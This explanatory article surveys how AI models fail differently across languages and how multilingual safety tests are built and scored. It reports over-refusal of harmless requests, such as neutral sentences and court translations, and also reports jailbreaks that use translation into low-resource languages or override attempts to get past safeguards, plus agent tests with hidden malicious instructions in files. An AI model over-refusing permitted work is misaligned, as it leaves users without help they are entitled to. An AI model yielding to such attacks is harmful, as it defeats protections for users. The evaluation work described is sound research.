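# Language-specific failures of AI models and whether targeted fixes carry over to other languages

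## What counts as a language-specific failure

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Companies use them to build chat assistants, translation tools and software agents. Most widely used models accept dozens of languages and use the same learned numbers, called weights, for all of them. A model may still answer a question well in English and badly in Yoruba, or decline a dangerous request in one language and carry it out in another.

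A language-specific failure occurs when a model behaves differently on equivalent requests because of the user's language. Equivalence can be hard to ensure, because a bad translation changes the request. A low score in German or Hindi does not establish that language is the cause. Kim, Uhlig and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, gave AI coding agents 300 programming tasks that native speakers had written in ten languages. The three best models did worst in Hindi and German. The researchers then replaced the instructions in three of the languages with English translations, kept everything else the same, and found that no pass rate changed by more than 7 points. The agents lacked local knowledge, such as Czech typesetting rules, so a user writing in English would have had the same problem.

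"The user's language" can also mean the language of the instruction, the material or the answer, so a tester has to record all three. In tests on court documents, *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) held the content fixed and varied the language of the instruction. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS when the instruction was in the language of the source text rather than the language of the requested translation.

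### Kinds of failure

Harmful compliance means doing something harmful because the user asked. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) sent seven models a request from a woman who wants help writing a letter to apologise to her partner for not letting him track her phone. Native speakers translated the request into eight languages, and it named no country, so language was the only cue. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, declined to write the letter in 84% of its English replies and 2% of its Chinese ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined every time in all nine languages. The woman's request is sincere, but most tests in this field use requests that are harmful in themselves and report an unsafe-response rate, the share of those requests that a model answers harmfully.

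Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model declines a harmless request, and it can affect English speakers more. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to complete 4,900 neutral sentences about social groups in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English and none in Swahili.

Language confusion means answering wholly or partly in a language the user did not want. In *KiranaBench* (2026), a simulation in which models run a neighbourhood shop, each supplier reads one language and ignores e-mails in any other. Gemma 4 never made this mistake with English suppliers, but it did in 42% of its e-mails to Hindi suppliers, and the orders in those e-mails went unfilled.

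A factual error is a wrong answer to a question that has a known correct answer. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether social media posts concerned COVID. It was right on 96.4% of the English posts and 92.4% of the Swahili versions of the same posts, though machine translation may account for part of the difference.

Weaker reasoning is harder to isolate. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) had seven copies of a model work together on exam questions. Accuracy was 75.0% when all of them used English and 67.5% when each used a different language, but the copies may have reasoned worse or just misread one another. Barua and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kim and colleagues, compared the language of reasoning directly. Models did better when they reasoned in English than in the user's language, and the gap was larger on problems with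 many steps.

A change in tone is the mildest kind of language-specific failure, and sometimes it isn't a failure at all. Zhang and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash stereotyped a group, its wording was neutral in 19.8% of English cases and 40.1% of Swahili cases. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes Farsi refusals that open with an explanation, whereas English refusals open with "I cannot". Farsi speakers may well find the explanation more polite.

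One kind of language-specific failure can be mistaken for another. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) reports results on trivia questions with a stray piece of Hindi in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave 58.2% of its answers in Hindi script, and its measured accuracy fell by 29 points. The grading was by exact match, so a correct name in the wrong script could count as a factual error.

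### Why languages differ

The most obvious reason a model fails in some languages and not others is the amount of text available for training. High-resource languages, such as English, have a lot of it, and low-resource languages, such as Yoruba, have little. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, estimates each language's share of its pages with an automatic detector. Zhang and colleagues cite its estimates of about 42.6% for English and 0.01% for Swahili, which has over 100 million speakers.

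The effect of scarce text is clearest in basic ability. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether five leading models could write long texts in the requested language, across 141 languages in six resource classes. All five almost always succeeded in the richest class, but their results differed clearly in the two poorest. Safety correlates less closely with resources. In the apology-letter study, the five models that sometimes wrote the letter protected the woman about as well in Catalan and Hebrew as in English, and worst in Chinese, which has far more text than Catalan or Hebrew.

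The second reason is how text is split into tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model processes. Programs called tokenizers do the splitting. They learn their fragments mostly from English, so they split many other languages into smaller pieces. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted tokens for 2,009 sentences and their translations. With the tokenizer OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, Hindi needs 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Odia 5.01 times and Santali 13.72 times. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports ratios of 1.85 for Yoruba and 7.36 for Amharic with the same tokenizer.

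Because companies charge by the token and limit how many tokens a model can take in at once, an Odia speaker pays about five times as much for the same content and can fit a fifth as much of it into a conversation. Better tokenizer design shrinks the gap. Hindi's figure was 4.78 with GPT-4's older tokenizer, while the tokenizer Sarvam built for Indian languages, used in its 30B and 105B models, stays at or below 2.50 for every language tested. Token counts explain cost much better than they explain safety behaviour. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that wrongly refused texts had about as many tokens as the rest in every language it covered.

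The third reason is safety training. Developers teach a model what to decline after it has learned its languages, mostly using English, and early tests found that this training works less well in other languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

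### Fine-tuning and preference tuning

Most repairs in this field use some form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. In the simplest version, each example pairs a request with a good answer. The training program calculates the probability the model assigns to that answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it.

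Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked better. A pair might set a polite refusal against a harmful answer, or an answer in Hindi against the same answer in English. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023. For each pair it computes a penalty, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty:

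$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)
$$

Here *x* is the request, *y<sub>w</sub>* the better answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the worse one. π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability from a frozen copy made before tuning. Each fraction therefore measures how much training has changed the probability of one answer. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which the developer chooses, sets how strongly a given change counts.

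At the start the model and its copy agree, so both fractions equal 1 and the penalty is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the penalty drops to about 0.626 when β is 0.1. The penalty depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it also falls if both become less likely and the worse one drops faster. Training can therefore lower the penalty while making the model more likely to give a third answer that nobody marked.

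The formula has no term for language. Training on a pair in English changes weights that the model also uses to produce Yoruba, and the effect on Yoruba output can't be predicted from the formula.

### The layers of a product

A deployed product combines a model with product rules: standing instructions, lists of supported languages, and code that blocks replies or passes the user to a person. Many companies also add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Any of these parts can fail while the others work. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in Igbo that the classifier labeled safe, and a blocking rule that searches for English words will miss their translations.

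The point of failure can vary even within one layer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models in seven languages and let them call an outside tool before replying. All the harmful answers observed from Qwen-3.5-27B came after a tool call. Gemma-4-31B also answered harmful requests without calling the tool, at rates that ranged from 1.7% to 24.5% across languages and were highest in Igbo. Fixing the tool step would not affect those direct answers.

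Product rules also need their own evidence. A company that wants to serve only the languages its model handles well cannot rely on the model to list them. Mukherjee and colleagues asked Llama 4 Maverick for such a list in 20 wordings, and it named anywhere from 1 to 183 languages. Test results apply only to the layers that the tester switched on. Chang and colleagues tested seven models through the developers' APIs with no standing instructions, so the consumer apps might behave better or worse.

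### Transfer

Transfer is the effect that a fix made with data in one language has in another. To measure it, a developer leaves at least one language out of the training data for the fix and tests the model in that language before and after. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on English refusals and holds out Swahili. The rate of unsafe responses in Swahili may fall, stay the same, or rise. It may also fall while something else gets worse, for example if the model starts refusing harmless Swahili requests too.

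If a fix changes nothing in another language, the model may never have had the failure in that language. GPT-5.2 refused no harmless sentences in Swahili, so a fix for its English over-refusal could not have reduced over-refusal in Swahili.

A side effect of training can easily be mistaken for success. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) examines English-only unlearning, which uses English data to train a model to forget chosen content. After this training, Qwen2 answered questions about that content mostly in Chinese, whatever language they were asked in. The scoring compared its words with a reference answer in the language of the question, so it scored close to zero in languages other than English, as it would have if it had forgotten the content. Llama 2, a model trained mainly on English, did not show this language confusion after the same training.

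The type of fix also seems to matter. Yong and colleagues cite studies in which training against toxic or biased text carried over to other languages, and others in which training to refuse did not. They treat the reason as an open question.

### How little of the research covers other languages

Evidence on such questions is thin because few safety researchers look beyond English. Yong and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 for "safe" and "safety", and found nearly 300 publications. They discarded the 28% unrelated to language model safety and recorded by hand which languages the rest covered.

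| Year | English only | Other languages or several |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 |

Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap, which grew in absolute terms from 5 papers to 83. The share of work that covers languages other than English hardly changed in the last two years, at a little under a quarter. Even that share overstates how well other languages are covered. Chinese, the second most studied language, appears about a tenth as often as English, and Afrikaans appears only in one paper that covers about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never name the language they studied, so readers can easily assume the results apply to other languages.

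The count leaves out the big machine-learning conferences and stops at 2024. A later review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), suggests that datasets still rarely cover the least-resourced languages. Chang and colleagues quote it as finding that 89.7% of the datasets include at least one of the best-resourced languages, while 7.7% include any of the least-resourced.

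## Building tests in each language

Published datasets leave out many languages, so a team often has to build its own test for the languages its users speak. The team chooses the languages, obtains prompts in each one and collects the model's answers. People or a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) then grade the answers, and the team reports the results by language and type of harm. The team's choices during this process can change a result by as much as the gap between languages it set out to measure.

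### Choosing the languages

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20, according to a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. The brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, deals with serious cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, but most of its advice on language coverage makes sense for other harms too.

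The forum suggests three tiers of testing. A developer would test most thoroughly in a set of high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available data. A second set would get basic testing. Low-resource languages would get a minimum safety check and some investment in research. The forum does not assign any language to a tier or define the minimum check, so two developers could follow the advice and test very different things.

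Tiers also work better for testing ordinary use than for testing deliberate misuse. An attacker can use a translation program to write in a language that few customers speak, and has good reason to pick one that the developer has barely tested. The forum therefore recommends testing resistance to attack in more languages than ordinary usage would justify.

### Translated, adapted and native prompts

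A team can translate English prompts, adapt them to local conditions, or collect material that native speakers wrote in their own language. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines all three methods in a benchmark of 45,000 entries in 12 languages. It groups the languages by their share of Common Crawl into high-resource (English, Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Czech), medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian and Serbian) and low-resource (Malay and Bengali).

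Translation is cheap and keeps the request the same, so a tester can compare languages directly if the translation is right. Ning and colleagues had people check samples of plain machine translation and found errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. In their improved method, a language model scores each draft for accuracy, local fit and whether it keeps the harmful intent, then rewrites drafts that score too low. Human annotators review the results. This cut the error rates to 12% for Bengali and 3% for Malay. Researchers have also found mistranslations in MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful prompts in ten languages. A garbled request can make a model look less safe than it is, if the model doesn't notice the harm, or safer, if it is unable to help with the request.

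Even a perfect translation of an English test misses harms that have no English counterpart, and it can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. For example, Canadian graders ran a Cantonese test in which one translated prompt concerned the misuse of a T. S. Eliot poem, but Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The forum adds that many multilingual benchmarks are translations of old English ones, which a model may have seen in training.

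Adapted prompts replace foreign names, laws and institutions with local ones. This makes them more realistic, but it also changes the request slightly, and the list of harms still comes from English. Adapted prompts are also not always harder for the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares English, translated and adapted prompts and reports results for four open models in eight languages. Adaptation raised the unsafe-response rate of Apertus-8B in all eight languages but lowered it in most of them for the other three models.

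Native prompts come closest to what local users write. Ning and colleagues took theirs from forums and social media, with help from native speakers, and consulted local laws. The Frontier Model Forum cites a challenge, organised by a Singapore government agency, in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested models in regional languages and drew out over 1,000 stereotypes. But scores are hard to compare across languages when the prompts differ. A better score in Thai than in Hungarian may only mean that the Thai prompts were easier.

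Collecting native text can introduce its own bias. Ning and colleagues used two safety classifiers to select harmful material from the text they had gathered. A classifier that fails to recognise a Serbian insult will drop it, so the benchmark may lack the cases that safety tools handle worst.

The *LinguaSafe* results show that resource class predicts safety poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability score (lower is better) was 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian, though both are medium-resource languages, and 14.0 in English. English has the lowest score for only four of the nine models, although Ning and colleagues write that most models did significantly better in English. The scores need careful reading because half of each comes from multiple-choice questions about recognising harmful content. Claude's low score in Thai also came with a high rate of over-refusal there.

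A team that can use both translated and native prompts should report the results separately. Translated prompts show whether the model treats the same request differently in another language, while native prompts show how it handles what people actually ask in that language.

### The joint exercise by government institutes

Government AI institutes went through the whole procedure together in the months up to February 2025. Singapore led the work, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Farsi refusals described earlier, reports the results. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which are open-weight models (anyone can download their weights). They published the scores under the names Model A and Model B, without revealing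 which was which.

The full set had 699 prompts in five harm categories. Of these, 251 tried to override the model's instructions or safeguards, which the institutes call jailbreaking, and 148 concerned privacy. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. Some prompts were deliberately harmless. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations of these prompts across nine languages, using both machine and human translation, and native speakers checked the results. For some languages, including Cantonese and Farsi, they translated only part of the set.

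Human graders judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Harmless but irrelevant answers counted as unacceptable, so the share of unacceptable answers can overstate the share that were unsafe. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Model A scored above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%. The institutes reported that results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English.

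The problems differ by language, which the averages don't show. The last column below gives the share of labels on which the model judge and the human grader disagreed.

| Language | Main findings | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers about as frequent as in English; few answers fully in Cantonese | 5% or less |
| English | Privacy protection weaker than in other languages | 5% or less |
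| Farsi | 21 of 496 answers unacceptable where the English one was acceptable | 8.9% |
| French | About 1 point from English on average | 8.3% |
| Japanese | Override attempts worked on the two models 63.7% and 33% of the time, against 26.3% and 23% in English | 18.9% |
| Kiswahili | The two models up to 31 points apart within a category | 5% or less |
| Korean | About half of answers to override attempts acceptable for at least one model | 6.7% |
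| Malay | Answers mixed with similar languages; some warnings followed by partial harmful instructions | 5% or less |
| Mandarin | Slightly behind English | 10.6% |
| Telugu | Invented or meaningless content in some answers | 15.0% |

Results also varied by type of harm. Protection against override attempts was weakest, especially outside English, while protection of intellectual property was strongest in most languages. For privacy, however, the English score was lower than the best score in another language, by about 8% for Model A and about 14% for Model B.

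The French results show why a team should report each harm separately. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on a set of privacy questions but 8 to 10 points worse on override attempts, which combined to a gap of about 1 point. Within the override attempts, acceptability ranged from over 90% for one technique to 20% for another.

Results are also harder to interpret when models answer in the wrong language. On one set of Japanese prompts, 62% of the outputs were in English. One model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. Safety scores from such tests measure how a model responds to Cantonese speakers, but they are little help in judging the safety of what it writes in Cantonese. Misreading a request can also make a model look safe, and some French answers counted as acceptable only for this reason.

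The institutes describe their findings as indicative. They graded a single run in each language, most languages had few graders, and Farsi had just one. The Farsi prompts were formal, though people may well chat with a model informally. But when an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts, the answers themselves differed in over 80% of cases, so differences between graders explain only a small part of the gap.

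### Checking the model judge

Human grading in ten languages is slow, so the institutes also tested whether a third model could do it. The most common disagreement between the model and the human graders was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. The model often accepted these answers because of the warning.

Japan's institute published full counts for 400 answers from each model, which show what the judge's errors do to a safety score.

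| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the human grader | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals according to the human grader | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

A team relying on the judge would have reported that 10% of Model 1's answers and 3% of Model 2's were unacceptable, when the human figures were 20% and 7.5%. The judge caught about half of Model 1's bad answers and just over a third of Model 2's. Its misses narrowed the measured gap between the models from about 13 percentage points to less than 8. It also missed more than half of Model 1's refusals, which would make any estimate of over-refusal unreliable.

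In this Japanese sample, the judge never rejected an answer that the human had accepted. A team could therefore trust its rejections in Japanese and have people review only the answers it passed. Doing the same in Kiswahili would be risky, because there the judge flagged answers that human graders found acceptable. In Farsi, it missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer, though Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. It also gave different verdicts on two versions of one fictional story, an English version whose hero had a Western name and a Farsi version whose hero had an Afghan name.

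Models used as graders seem to struggle with subtle harms in many languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites tests in 28 languages in which such models had difficulty with harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions.

For these reasons the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to validate a judge separately in each language and cultural context before relying on it. In practice, native speakers label a sample of answers, and the team compares their labels with the judge's in a table like the one above. For CBRN and cyber risks the graders also need expert knowledge of the subject, and few people have both that knowledge and fluency in a language such as Telugu. The forum also wants developers to publish how often graders disagreed. It sets no minimum level of agreement, so each developer has to decide when a judge is good enough.

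The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison, because the judge's miss rate can differ between models, as it did in Japanese. Graders should not see the judge's verdicts. In the joint exercise they could see both the verdicts and the name of the model, which may have led them to agree with the judge more often and made disagreement look rarer than it was.

"Disagreement" between judge and human needs a definition, because the rate can depend on what they are judging. The French team found that judge and human agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but on two of the three prompt sets they disagreed in 8% of cases on whether it was a refusal. A judge could be good enough for measuring one and not the other.

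### Testing agents

Agents use tools such as e-mail or a browser, so a test has to cover what they do as well as what they write. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same network of institutes extended its method to agents. The network gave two models 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. It added Hindi to its earlier list of languages and removed Cantonese and Malay.

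Translating the tasks was fairly easy, but translating the tools was harder. A tool is a piece of code with names, descriptions and stored data, and the institutes had to decide which parts a programmer in each country would write in the local language. They agreed to follow local coding practice as far as they could, because translating everything would have produced software that nobody uses, and leaving everything in English would have tested only part of what a local product contains.

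The institutes also changed their grading in response to the first exercise. They used two model judges instead of one and translated the instructions for agents and judges into the language of each task. Human graders recorded separately whether the output was in the right language, made sense, contained made-up information and was consistent with the agent's actions. An agent that announces a refusal in Hindi and then makes the payment would fail the consistency check.

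The definition of a pass varied with the task. The agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it outright. When a harmless task involved a file with hidden malicious instructions, the agent had to ignore or refuse those instructions without refusing the whole task. A pass rate pooled across tasks therefore doesn't distinguish harmful compliance from over-refusal.

The pass rate also mixes safety with ability. Graders marked a run "not applicable" if, for example, a technical fault made it impossible to judge, but the pass rate still includes those runs in its denominator. An agent that breaks down more often in Telugu would therefore get a lower safety score there without doing anything more harmful. The formula for disagreement between judges and humans excludes these runs, so the two percentages cover different sets of tasks.

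### How the metric changes the result

Whether a model appears safer in English can depend on the test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but between 5 and 8 in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Ning and colleagues found that the same model had high rates of unsafe answers in English as well as in Serbian, Korean and Bengali. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so neither result refutes the other.

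One difficulty is choosing which requests to count when calculating the rate of harmful answers. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, defines one rate over all requests and another over only the requests the model did not refuse. If a model refuses 80 of 100 requests and answers 10 of the other 20 harmfully, the first rate is 10% and the second is 50%. The first is the usual unsafe-response rate. The second measures how often the model's answers are harmful when it doesn't refuse, but it can rise just because the model refuses more of the requests it used to answer harmlessly.

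The same work adds a comprehension rate, the share of prompts that the model understood. Without it, a low unsafe-response rate in Yoruba could mean either that the model avoids unsafe answers or that it didn't understand the prompts. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* shows this problem in Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model. On harmful prompts that mixed languages, a grader with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would have scored the model 96% safe. But about 30% of its replies were confused, and the researchers gave these a separate label.

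Rewarding consistency can also backfire. *HerHealthEval* (2026) tests how models handle messages about women's health. After fine-tuning in several languages, one model rated about 173 of 174 cases that called for a doctor as routine, in both French and Arabic. Its score for consistent risk ratings in French rose from 0.544 to 0.978 because it now gave almost every case the same rating.

A single score for harmful and harmless requests would hide whether a model refuses too little or too much. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small models in English and 11 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but its refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7%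 in the other languages. Llama needs a fix that makes it refuse more in Turkish, but the same fix would make Qwen's over-refusal worse.

In the widest recent comparison, *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To try to isolate the effect of language, Migone counted only requests that a model answered safely in English and measured the share it answered unsafely in translation. The average rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

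These rates do not show which model is safest. Migone computed them in three ways from the same set of answers, each with a different rule for which English answers to include, and nine of the ten models changed rank from one method to another.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose Model X answers all 100 requests safely in English, and Model Y answers only the 60 easiest safely. In translation, X gives unsafe answers to 6 of those 60 and to 24 of the 40 hard ones, while Y gives unsafe answers to 12 of the 60. If each model is scored on the requests it handled safely in English, X has an unsafe-answer rate of 30% and Y has 20%. X looks worse because its score includes the 40 hard requests, which are left out of Y's score because Y didn't handle them safely in English. On the 60 requests that both models handled safely in English, X's rate is 10% and Y's is still 20%.

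Chance can also inflate this kind of rate. A model whose answers vary may respond safely to a request once and unsafely the next time, even in English. Repeating the English test and applying the same formula would show how much of the apparent language effect comes from this ordinary variation.

Translation quality remains a problem even with this design. Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for most models. The models may be riskier in those languages, or the translations may have been worse, and the study could not determine which. Models also differed in which languages were riskiest, and those differences held up under every control.

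Migone also has a commercial interest in the subject. Welo Data (2026) names him as its vice president of research and innovation, and the company sells multilingual data for training AI, so it benefits when developers conclude that they need more of it. His results shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, and the finding that rankings are unstable makes them harder to use in a sales pitch. Because of that instability, a developer choosing between models has reason to settle on the formula before seeing any scores, and to publish the underlying counts so that others can try a different formula.

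## Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests in English and to 14% of the same requests in Bengali. The model may be weak at refusing in any language and fail more often when a request is slightly harder, or it may handle Bengali badly. A faulty translation may have made some requests look innocent, or the requests may mention things that mean little to a Bengali speaker. If the figures come from a finished product, its safety classifier may also miss harm in Bengali that it catches in English. Fine-tuning the model on Bengali refusals would fix only some of these problems, so a team needs to find out which it has.

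### Ruling out a faulty test

A test is easier to fix than a model, so it makes sense to check the test first. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) did this for MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a high-resource language, but most of that gap came from errors in the test. The grading program assumed English number formatting, so it misread French answers that wrote two thousand as "2.000". Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points. Correcting mistranslated and ambiguous questions added another 8.4, and the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2. Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score rose from 45.2% to 91.2% after corrections, mainly because the program could now recognise Bengali numerals.

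Errors in the test explained only part of the gap. On the corrected test, the smaller GPT-OSS 20B still solved only 81.2% of the problems in Swahili, against 99.6% in English. The corrections may inflate the strongest models' scores, because the researchers looked for errors in questions that most strong models got wrong and kept revising those questions until models could solve them.

Repeating a test can show whether a translation is at fault. An agent should fail every time if the translation has made the task impossible, but should sometimes succeed if it is only making occasional mistakes. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents three times on each of a set of everyday tasks with tools such as e-mail and a calendar, in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. All seven did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points.

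The results for Claude Opus 4.7 fit that reasoning. A language model compared Claude's failed runs in other languages with successful English runs of the same task and assigned a cause to each failure. Translation defects accounted for 59% of failures on tasks Claude never solved in the other language, but only 12% on tasks it solved at least once. For example, one task asked for calendar events whose titles began with a certain word. The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used words for job titles instead of event titles, and Claude failed all three attempts in each of those languages. It succeeded every time in English and Indonesian.

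Caciolai and colleagues weighted the two groups by how often they occurred and attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation and 10% to faulty grading. Human reviewers agreed with the assigned cause in 128 of 140 cases. A team that can't check every translation could therefore start with the tasks that always fail in one language and succeed in English.

If the test is sound, the next step is to check whether the failure is related to language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sorted the errors that one large Qwen model made on multilingual tests in 11 languages. Most came from faulty reasoning or missing facts, and few from misreading the question. Training on more text in the user's language may do little to fix errors like these.

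### A formula for separating the causes

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes of safety failures. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a right answer is a safe one.

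Exam designers also look for questions that are unfair to one group. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that such a question works differently for two groups even when their ability is the same, because of a bias or ambiguity in the question. A request that most models refuse in English and answer in Swahili may be a question of this kind. The Stanford formula gives this effect its own term, τ:

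$$
P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(\theta + \delta) - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)\big]\Big)
$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, as in the preference tuning formula, but the β here is unrelated to the one in that formula. The first bracket describes how safe the model is and the second how difficult the request is. The more the first exceeds the second, the more likely a safe answer is.

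| Symbol | What it measures | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety | General safety training |
| δ | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) this model is in this language than its general safety suggests | Safety training for this model in this language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | More training examples of that kind of harm |
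| γ | Extra difficulty that the language adds to every request, for every model | Better training text in the language, after a check of the translations |
| τ | Extra difficulty of one request in one language, for every model | A corrected translation, or training examples of that request in that language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | None for the model; a request with a very low α tells the tester little |

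In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, because English is the reference against which the formula measures other languages.

In an invented example, a request has α = 1.5 and β = −1, and a model has θ = 1 and δ = 0. In English the brackets differ by 2, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 3. The function σ turns 3 into a 95.3% chance of a safe answer, so the unsafe rate is 4.7%. In a language with γ = 0.2, the unsafe rate rises to 6.3%. If this request also has τ = 0.6 in that language, the unsafe rate rises to 14.2%.

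The same extra difficulty raises the unsafe rate more in a weaker model. With θ = 0 instead of 1, the unsafe rate would be 18.2% in English and 42.6% in Bengali. The gap would be 24 points instead of 9, even though the language and the request are no harder. Comparing two models by their gaps in percentage points can therefore make one look especially weak in Bengali when it is weaker at refusing in general.

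We can't tell which term is responsible from one model's answers to one request, because setting δ to −0.6 and τ to zero would also give 14.2%. If other models also do poorly on that request in that language, τ is the better explanation. If this model does poorly on many requests in that language and the others don't, δ is the better explanation.

Even a full set of results leaves some ambiguity, because raising γ and lowering every τ in the language by the same amount changes none of the predictions. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by choosing as anchors the 40 requests whose difficulty varied least between languages and holding their τ close to zero. The method also assumes that most other τ values are small. Good anchors were hard to identify. In simulations built to resemble the real data, half of all requests were harder or easier in some languages, and 27% of the chosen anchors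 came from that half.

### When English is the least safe language

The Stanford group applied the formula to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of the ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses.

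English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Most of that difference came from Grok models that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% and 18.8% respectively.

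Several of the 22 configurations are the same model at different settings, so they aren't independent cases. Counting one configuration per model gives 6 out of 16. DeepSeek's unsafe-response rate averaged only about 3% across the ten languages, so its weakness in English probably matters much less than Grok's.

Earlier research had suggested the opposite. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites two influential results. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages raised their success rate against a leading model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Deng and colleagues, who built MultiJail, found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) cites similar results from another test set, XSafety, on which all four models tested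 were less safe outside English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review from August 2026, still describes the evidence for greater risk in low-resource languages as consistent.

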